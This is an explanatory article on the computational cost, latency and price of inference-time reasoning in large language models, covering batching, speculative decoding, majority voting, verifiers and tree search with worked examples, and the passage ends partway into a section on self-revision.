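# The cost and latency of inference-time reasoning in large language models, and how inference compares with training over a model's life

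## How language models use computing power, time and money

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A developer trains the model over weeks or months and then runs it to answer users' questions, a stage called inference. For a long time, the main way to get better answers was to train a larger model on more text. Developers now also use more computation on each question by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, make many attempts, or search over partial solutions and revise its work. These methods, known as inference-time reasoning, add to the cost and waiting time of every question that uses them, by an amount that depends on what the hardware does when a model reads and writes.

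### Tokens, parameters and training

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens by byte-pair encoding, which merges symbols that often occur side by side. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the text abcababc. The pair ab occurs most often, so a new symbol, d, replaces it, giving dcddc. Another new symbol, e, then replaces dc, giving ede. On English text, this procedure turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

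The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in the model's matrices. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts each parameter to make the right token more likely. Post-training then uses example conversations, human preferences and reinforcement learning to turn this predictor into a model that answers questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the software reinforces the attempts that score well. Gschwind, in *AI*, points out that reinforcement learning depends on efficient inference, because the model has to write out its attempts before they can be scored. Part of a training run therefore uses the same kind of computation as answering a user.

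### Counting operations

Almost all of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two floating-point operations (FLOP). A dense model uses all N of its parameters for every token, so it needs about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

Training takes three times as much computation per token as a forward pass alone, because it adds a backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the chain rule to derive how much computation this adds. For each matrix, the backward pass needs two more products of the same size as the one in the forward pass. One gives the gradient for the matrix's parameters, and the other gives the gradient for its inputs, which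 is needed for the preceding layer's calculation. Across all the matrices, each of these products adds 2N FLOP per token to the forward pass's 2N, where N is the number of parameters. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both rules leave out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the source of both rules, could ignore it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the extra computation per token at four FLOP times the number of layers, the attention width and the length of the text so far. (Kaplan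 and colleagues use two instead of four, which fits the average over a training text, because a token has on average half the text before it.) For Llama 3 70B, an openly released model from Meta with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that is about 2.6 million FLOP for every token of context. Attention therefore adds 2% to the 2N estimate after 1,000 tokens and doubles it after about 53,000.

Mixture-of-experts models split part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so N in the arithmetic rules should count only the active parameters. The machine must still hold every expert in memory, and a group of tokens processed together soon uses nearly all of them. By Erdil's formula, if each token uses one expert in eight at random, 32 tokens will on average use almost 99% of the experts.

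### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

When a request arrives, the model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. For every token, each layer computes two sets of numbers, the keys and values, which are used to compute attention for later tokens. The server stores them in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

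The next stage, decode, generates the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Each step runs a single token through the entire network, reads the cache, and adds that token's keys and values to it.

Prefill and decode depend on different parts of the hardware. By Erdil's figures, an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In prefill, the chip reads a matrix once and uses it for hundreds or thousands of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode for a single user, it performs only two operations with each two-byte parameter it reads, or one per byte. More than 99% of the arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused, and how fast the model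 writes depends on how fast the chip can read its memory.

Servers can lower the cost per token by batching, which means processing several users' requests together. If a hundred users want an answer at once, the server can read each matrix from memory once and apply it to each user's latest token. Up to a critical batch size, roughly 300 on an H100 at 16 bits, the extra arithmetic fits into time the chip would otherwise waste, so doubling the number of users nearly halves the cost per token.

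Serving more users at once produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer, because users share the model's weights but not their key-value caches. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* works through an older model, LLaMA 2 13B, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context per user. At best, a lone user gets a token every 5 milliseconds, or 200 a second. Sixteen users together get 788 a second, but each waits 20 milliseconds per token. With 240 users, the total would rise only to 964 a second, each user would wait a quarter of a second per token, and the caches would need more than ten times the memory that the chips have. If the cache were a fifth of the size, 240 users would get about 4,500 tokens a second in total, and each would wait 53 milliseconds per token. Newer models shrink the cache by letting several attention heads share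 one set of keys and values.

Serving software can use continuous batching, which keeps the batch full by starting a waiting request as soon as another finishes. Prefix caching saves computation by reusing the cache when several requests begin with the same text, as the turns of one conversation do. When prefill and decode share a machine, processing one user's long prompt can pause everyone else's answers, so large services often run the two phases on separate machines and send the cache across the network.

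### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity, in this case to speed up a single answer. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a method in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass, much as it would process a prompt. The method keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution. The paper proves that the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own output, so the speedup does not reduce quality.

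If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, one pass yields (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5 this is 3.69, so generation is up to 3.69 times as fast. But the large model checks six positions to get those tokens, so the arithmetic per token rises by a factor of 1.63. On T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, the measured speed-up was two- to threefold.

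Drafting may help less in a busy data centre, where the spare computing capacity it relies on may already be in use. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested EAGLE-3, a popular drafting method, on a coding agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The method was over 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding with one request at a time, but slower with batches above 32. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports the same decline on two kinds of GPU, and at high load even a one-token draft could slow the system down. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured several variants on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and found that the large model's checking took most of the time and that real gains fell well short of the theoretical limit. The headline speedups of two or three times therefore apply to lightly loaded machines, and a provider that fills its batches to save money should expect less.

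### Waiting time and total work

Engineers measure the user's wait with two numbers. Time to first token is the time between sending a request and receiving the first token. It includes prefill and any time in a queue, so it can be long even when the engine is fast, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) notes. Time per output token is the average wait for each token after the first. For an answer of n tokens, total latency is the time to first token plus n − 1 times the time per output token. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), chat services typically aim for a first token within half a second to two seconds, and for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token after that. A reasoning model's early tokens may be reasoning that the user never sees, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) adds a time to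 first visible token.

Methods of inference-time reasoning that require the same total work, meaning all the computation spent on a question, can differ tenfold in latency. For example, a model that writes ten separate 1,000-token answers in parallel does about as much decoding work as it would for a single 10,000-token answer, but the user waits only about a tenth as long.

### Four measures of cost

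The computing resources a model uses can be measured in FLOP, accelerator-hours, dollars or joules, and no fixed rate converts one into another. A FLOP count depends on the model and the number of tokens, and is the same on any machine. Accelerator-hours measure how long the work occupies chips, which also depends on how much of each chip's capacity the work can use. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, assumes that training uses 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP keep 8,960 TPU v5p chips busy for 44 days, or about 9.5 million chip-hours. Decoding for a single user may use well under 1% of capacity, so an operation can take far more chip time at inference than in training. Comparing the two in FLOP alone will therefore understate inference's share of chip time.

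The cost in dollars depends on the price of the chip. How To Scale Your Model quotes Google Cloud rates of 4.20 dollars an hour for a v5p chip and 1.20 dollars for a v5e. At these rates, the same arithmetic costs about 50% more on the v5p when both chips run at full speed. The energy figure in joules depends on how much power the hardware draws, which does not fall to zero while a chip waits for its memory, and on whether the figure includes cooling and the rest of the building.

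The price that a customer pays for access through a company's programming interface (API) is a less direct measure of computation than the provider's own cost. *A2Optimizer* (2026) gives the provider's cost per token as the hourly cost of a GPU divided by the tokens it produces in that hour. Chips and power are largely fixed costs, so a half-empty server raises the provider's cost per token without changing the list price. The price may also cover staff, research and free users, or a company may sell at a loss to win customers. Erdil compared 2024 prices for two Llama 3 models with a simple estimate of GPU rental and found markups of less than a factor of two. But many companies compete to serve those open models, and the rental rate already includes the cloud company's margin. The list price is a much weaker guide to cost when a model has only one seller.

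### A worked example

Suppose Llama 3 70B runs on eight H100s, receives a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes an answer of either 500 or 10,000 tokens. This example uses Erdil's assumptions that each chip rents for 2 dollars an hour and sustains 70% of its peak arithmetic speed and 75% of its peak memory speed. Prefill takes 141 trillion FLOP and at least 25 milliseconds. Each decode step reads 140 gigabytes of weights, plus 0.33 gigabytes of cache per user for every 1,000 tokens. With one user, a step takes about 7 milliseconds. With 100 users whose answers are all the same length, a step averages 9 milliseconds for the short answers and 17 for the long ones, whose caches together are larger than the model's weights.

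| Per answer, prompt included | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 213 trillion FLOP | 1,700 trillion FLOP | 8 |
| Wait, one user | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 20 |
| Wait, 100 users | 4.6 seconds | 170 seconds | 37 |
| Chip time, one user | 29 GPU-seconds | 574 GPU-seconds | 20 |
| Chip time, 100 users | 0.57 GPU-seconds | 13.8 GPU-seconds | 24 |
| Rental cost, one user | 1.6 cents | 32 cents | 20 |
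| Rental cost, 100 users | 0.03 cents | 0.77 cents | 24 |
| Chip energy at the rated 700 watts, 100 users | 400 joules | 9,700 joules | 24 |

The long answer has 20 times as many tokens as the short one but takes only 8 times the arithmetic, because both requests include the work of reading the prompt. On the shared machine, however, it costs 24 times as much and takes 37 times as long, because each step has to read a growing cache. Sharing the machine cuts the cost of either answer by a factor of 40 to 50. The added delay is hardly noticeable for the short answer, but the wait for the long one more than doubles.

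These times are lower bounds, because they leave out queueing and communication between chips. Erdil's fuller calculation, which includes communication, gives each user 69 tokens a second on eight H100s with a batch of 127, compared with about 109 for the short answers here. Renting more chips increases the speed only up to a limit, because the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Erdil estimates that even with 8-bit weights, speculative decoding and no regard for cost, this language model can reach at most 189 tokens a second, on about 24 chips, which is still 53 seconds for the 10,000 tokens.

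## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Serving software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. The simplest kind of inference-time reasoning generates N answers, called samples, and returns one of them. Self-consistency, or majority voting, returns the most common final answer, so it works best when answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Best-of-N returns the sample that does best according to a verifier, which is a program, model or test that scores or checks each sample. Coverage, which programmers call pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. A perfect verifier would achieve exactly this score, so no method that returns one of the samples can beat it.

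### What N samples cost

With prefix caching, the server processes the shared prompt only once, then generates N outputs and does any verification. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, 40 samples of 500 tokens each need about 3,000 trillion FLOP, or 14 times the arithmetic of a single answer. Chip time on the busy machine rises more, about 26-fold, because decoding takes up a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. A customer who sends 40 separate requests may have to pay for the prompt 40 times.

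Checking answers with a few unit tests takes little computation. Using a verifier model as large as the model that generated the answers roughly doubles the arithmetic, because the verifier has to process every answer.

The samples can all run at once, unlike successive revisions of a single answer. On an otherwise idle machine, 40 samples of equal length would take about 4.0 seconds in the same example, against 3.6 for one. But real samples differ in length, and a vote over all of them has to wait for the slowest. If each sample finishes within time t with probability F(t), all N finish by then with probability F(t)^N. If one answer in 20 takes more than a minute, the chance that at least one of 40 samples does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

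Even with enough hardware to generate all the answers in parallel, a system that needs every answer must wait for the longest one. If answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 300, the longest of 10 samples averages about 1,460 tokens, the longest of 40 about 1,650 and the longest of 100 about 1,750. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) measured the same effect in a tutoring system that makes three different model calls in parallel. Each call had a median time of 2.9 to 3.0 seconds, but the median wait for all three was 4.0 seconds. On a faster service tier, where times varied less, the calls had medians of 1.7 to 2.2 seconds and the median wait for all three was 2.4 seconds.

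When the hardware and the deadline are fixed, extra samples can make the result worse. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to AIMO 3, a contest to solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems in five hours on a single H100. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, lowered the score from 31 to 26. Each attempt had less time, and single-attempt accuracy fell from 61% to 52%.

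### Coverage and voting when errors are independent

If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, all k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the probability that at least one sample is right, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 5% of the time has a coverage of 96% with 64 samples.

A vote needs the right answer to be common, whereas coverage needs it to appear only once. On a question with two possible answers and an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

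Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i samples are right. With p = 0.6, the vote is right 68% of the time with 5 samples and 79% with 15. With p = 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time with 5 samples and 21% with 15, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model prefers.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, because it only needs to be more common than each of the others. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost certainly choose the right one. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, a large vote will almost certainly choose that wrong answer.

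Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced voting among sampled answers in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to different answers. They drew 40 samples per question from four models with 20 billion to 540 billion parameters, averaged the results over 10 runs, and compared them with a single answer generated by always picking the most probable token. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, while the smallest model's accuracy rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the gain with a fraction of the computation.

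### When the samples make the same mistake

The calculations above assume that p is the same for every question. In practice, a model easily answers some questions correctly and makes the same mistake on others nearly every time, so if the first sample is wrong, the second is more likely to be wrong too. Across the benchmark, errors on the same question are therefore correlated, even though the software draws each sample independently.

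For the same average accuracy, coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct sample) is lower when accuracy varies between questions. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half. Its average accuracy is 5%, but 64 samples per question give a coverage of about 50%, compared with 96% if it were right 5% of the time on every question. More samples can't raise coverage above 50%.

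Voting over many samples can be no more accurate than taking a single sample. For example, on a set of two-answer questions, a model might be right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest. A single sample is then right 60% of the time on average. A vote over many samples gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it also scores about 60%.

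A standard formula treats n samples as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between two samples' errors. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the example just given, ρ is 0.56, so any number of samples is equivalent to fewer than two independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example with ρ = 0.1, where a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten. The formula describes how much the vote share varies, but does not by itself determine which answer wins. *Odds Law* proves that if the right answer has more than half the probability on every question, voting still converges on the right answer and correlation only slows the convergence.

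Nitarach's paper reports a negative correlation between samples on all 19 problems where it could compute one, which would make samples more useful than independent votes. But these values are no evidence about how the model behaves, because the paper's formula takes the model's accuracy from the same N attempts whose correlation it is estimating. The formula therefore reduces to −1/(N − 1) whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. The reported values include −0.143, which it always gives for eight attempts, and −0.5, which it always gives for three.

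Other measurements point to strong correlation between answers. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-represented group. Using different models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the vote counted weaker models equally with the best one, which would have lowered its score even without shared mistakes.

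Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions. Both models are weak on this test, so their most common answer is often wrong. A stronger model should have fewer questions on which voting hurts.

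### Finding the right answer among many

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how high coverage can get by drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem on sets of mathematics and programming problems. They estimated coverage for smaller budgets from the same samples. If C of N samples are right, the chance that a random group of k samples contains at least one right answer is 1 − C(N − C, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over the problems gives the coverage at k.

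Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, coverage on a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the curve roughly followed c = exp(akᵇ), where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On any single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with more samples, but coverage across a benchmark rises more slowly because many of its problems are ones the model solves only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

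On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Even five attempts were good value at 2024 prices:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | 10.80 dollars |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | 39 dollars |
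| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | 51 dollars |

In these figures, an issue counts as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer fixing a new bug may have no such tests, and would then need another way to identify a correct attempt.

Choosing the right answer from many samples turned out to be harder than generating it. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to choose the right answer by voting, by using a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by weighting the votes with the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the best accuracy from any of these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A right answer that appears once in a thousand samples adds to coverage, but voting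 will not select it, and the reward model could not reliably identify it. Beyond about 100 samples, the extra computation was therefore of little use without a better way to check the answers.

The gap between the voting score and coverage is smaller for a stronger model with fewer samples, but it remains. In Nitarach's contest entry, the larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs of an eight-sample vote, and its best run scored 42. The contest's hosts estimated the model's coverage at about 45.5 problems with 20 samples and 49 with 100.

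### Verifiers that make mistakes

A checker for formal mathematical proofs can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem, so a system can keep sampling proofs until one passes. Most verifiers are less reliable. Unit tests check a program on only some inputs, and a model that judges answers can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), further sampling does not correct the error.

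Suppose every right answer passes and each wrong answer passes with probability f. If the software returns the first answer that passes, that answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model answers correctly 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Only 51% of the accepted answers are correct, although 64 samples have a 96% chance of including at least one correct answer. With the same verifier and p = 0.6, 97% of accepted answers are correct. A verifier that works well for a strong model can therefore be unreliable for a weak one, because the weak model produces many more wrong answers for each correct one.

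Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested resampling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Programs that passed the original tests failed the hidden tests more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, a program that passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could make those models match GPT-4o.

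They also asked when sampling should stop if a wrong program does harm. A correct program scored one point, a wrong program that passed the tests (a false positive) lost a set number of points, and finding no passing program scored zero. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even when computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts. The models solve easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be a false positive. The best limit depends on the penalty and the model, and for some model families it was much higher when the penalty was low.

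These results apply to verifiers that accept or reject each answer separately. A ranker, which returns the candidate with the highest score, has a related weakness, because more samples give it more chances to score a wrong answer too highly. Verifiers can also reject good answers. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Rejecting good answers wastes samples, but it is less serious than accepting a wrong one as long as some correct answers still pass.

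### Smaller gains on stronger models

Voting has fewer errors to correct when a model is usually right the first time. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples, using another model call rather than a simple count to pick the most consistent answer. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several documents, taking 20 samples from the smaller model, Flash-Lite, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and used about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the larger model, Pro, went from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with 3 and 99.6% with 15. Flash-Lite's accuracy on the same problems peaked at around 10 samples and dipped slightly after 15.

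Loo concludes that self-consistency has become wasteful as a default. The cost figures support this for easy questions, but the test gives little evidence about hard ones. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so its gain on HotpotQA is a single question, and the dip on MATH-500 could be chance. Pro could have gained at most two points, but voting removed four-fifths of its errors, and 3 samples were enough to remove three-fifths. The larger reduction might be worth 15 times the tokens to a user who needs very few mistakes.

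*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares wrong answers from the open model Qwen3 with and without a long chain of reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so the comparison separates the effect of reasoning from that of a stronger model. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode, with two sizes of Qwen3 and five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. They matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the rate was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. This makes voting less useful on the problems that remain difficult, because agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

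However, reasoning also leaves fewer such problems. Across a wider group of eight model set-ups, going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 added 1.1 points for those that reason and 3.5 for those that don't. This removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the reasoning set-ups had fewer errors to begin with. Eight samples still use about eight times as many output tokens as one, and each reasoning sample is usually longer, so every extra point takes many more tokens than it did in 2022.

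Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, and none reliably beat an unweighted vote.

### Stopping when the answers agree

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes money on easy questions. If the first four of 40 answers are the same, the other 36 will rarely change the result. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one sample at a time and stops once the leading answer is likely to stay ahead.

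The rule compares only the two most common answers, which have v₁ and v₂ votes. It starts with a uniform prior on the leader's true share of their combined votes, so the votes give a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution for that share. Sampling stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half is above 95%. Four identical answers are enough, since they give 96.9%, but if one sample disagrees, the leader needs six votes.

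Sampling only until enough answers agree took 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed budget, and up to 7.9 times fewer, in tests of three models on 17 sets of reasoning and programming tasks. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The saving depends on how often a model's answers agree. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed an average of 10 samples instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22.

Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, found a larger saving on five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adaptive-Consistency used 7.2 samples on average to match the 84.6% accuracy of 40 samples. They also had each model alternate between reasoning in words and writing a program to compute the answer, stopping as soon as one answer of each kind agreed. This took 4.3 samples on average and scored 85.4%. Two samples were enough for 78.6%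 of the questions, and total tokens per question fell from about 82,000 to 8,300. Models tend to make arithmetic errors when they reason in words and to set up the problem wrongly when they write programs, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar samples. Stopping when two answers of the same kind agreed gave lower accuracy. The combined method still fails when both approaches misread the question in the same way.

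Stopping early when samples agree saves computation but does not correct an error that the model makes repeatedly. Bahuguna drew eight samples, stopped if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64. This used 63% to 71% as many samples as always drawing 64, with almost the same accuracy. But even when Qwen's samples agreed most, their shared answer was right only about half the time.

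Drawing samples one after another also makes the user wait longer. An average of 7.2 samples takes about seven times as long as one, whereas 40 parallel samples with the spread of lengths assumed earlier would take only about 1.65 times as long. As a compromise, Nitarach's contest system started eight attempts together and cancelled the rest as soon as four agreed. This saves less computation than sampling one at a time, because the cancelled attempts have already used some, but the system need not wait for the slowest sample if four agree early.

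## Search, self-revision and multi-step agents

A system that samples complete answers finishes even the hopeless attempts, because it checks nothing until the end. Other methods use intermediate results to decide what the model should do next. Tree search scores unfinished answers and continues the best ones. In self-revision, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. An agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. These methods can avoid wasted work, but some of their model calls have to wait for others, and many calls reread text the model has already processed.

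### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, divided a solution into "thoughts", pieces of text large enough to judge, such as a line of arithmetic or a plan for an essay. The simplest version of their search repeats three operations:

1. The model proposes several next thoughts for each partial solution.
2. The model evaluates each of the extended solutions, often more than once.
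3. The software keeps the best few and discards the rest.

The main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player might start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then use 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, GPT-4 rated each candidate's chance of reaching 24 three times, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the software kept the best five candidates.

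Suppose a search has d steps, keeps b partial solutions, makes k proposals from each and evaluates every proposal v times. Each step then needs at most b·k proposals and b·k·v evaluations, so the whole search needs at most

d·b·k·(1 + v)

model calls. With d = 3, b = 5, k = 5 and v = 3, that is 300 calls. The real number is lower, because the search starts from one state instead of five, which brings it down to 220. If a single call lists all five proposals for a state, as in the Game of 24 prompt, it falls to 176. In every case the calls form only six sequential rounds, because all the proposals in a step can run at once, and so can all the evaluations. The user waits for the slowest call in each round.

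Yao and colleagues compared the search with 100 independent attempts on 100 fairly hard games, at 2023 prices:

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Price per game | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, best of 100 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 0.13 dollars | 33% |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 6,700 | 2,200 | 0.47 dollars | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 5,500 | 1,400 | 0.74 dollars | 74% |

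The "best of 100" rows show coverage, which is a fair measure here because a few lines of code can check whether an equation makes 24. A majority vote over 100 chains of thought, which does not use such a check, solved only 9%.

The printed price of the search is hard to reconcile with its token counts. The search should have cost a little under 40 cents at the rates implied by the other two rows. It cost a dollar per solved game at the printed price, about the same as the 100 chains of thought, and about half that at the lower price. Direct answers were cheaper still, at 39 cents per solved game, but solved less than half as many games as the search.

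The search did well because about 60% of GPT-4's ordinary chains of thought made the game unsolvable with their first equation. On 100 GSM8K questions, where GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, a simple tree search raised accuracy only from 86% to 90%.

Evaluations make up three-quarters of the 300 calls in the bound, so a cheaper evaluator can save a lot of money. When Yao and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to evaluate GPT-4's proposals, the success rate fell from 74% to 64%. It fell to 31% when GPT-3.5 made the proposals and GPT-4 evaluated them, so the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the evaluations in this game.

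A bad evaluator can still discard the right answer. For 20 small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until the evaluator rejects it and then backtracks. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct solutions because it didn't recognise a rare word. Without this pruning, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5% because the search wasted more of its 100 steps on bad branches. But the unpruned search also reached the full solution to three puzzles that the pruned search never solved.

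### Monte Carlo tree search

The search used for the Game of 24 keeps the same number of partial solutions at every step. Monte Carlo tree search instead uses the results so far to decide which branch to explore next. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) adapted it to language models under the name LATS in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*.

Each iteration starts at the root of the tree and follows the most promising child at every level until it reaches a leaf. The model then samples several actions from that leaf, the environment returns the result of each, and the model scores the new states. The search continues from the highest-scoring one until the attempt ends, then updates the value of every state along the path. If the attempt failed, the model writes a note on what went wrong for use in later attempts.

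To choose between children, the search computes

V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

for each child s, where V(s) is the average result of attempts through that child, N(s) is its number of visits, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets how much the search favours unexplored branches. Suppose w = 1 and the parent has had ten visits. One child has an average result of 0.7 over eight visits, and another has 0.5 over two. Their scores are 1.24 and 1.57, so the search tries the less explored child. If that attempt earns zero, the child's average falls to 0.33 and its score to 1.23, just below the other child's new score of 1.25. The search then goes back to the stronger branch.

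Each choice depends on the previous results, so the iterations have to run largely in sequence. Only children sampled from the same state can run in parallel. The search also has to be able to return to an earlier state. This is easy for text, which the software can resubmit, but an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. Zhou and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agent could be reset to an earlier state.

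Tree searches can also waste a limited budget. According to *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), existing methods generally neither penalise expensive actions nor change how widely they search as the budget runs out.

### Revising an answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms, so the prompt gets longer every round.

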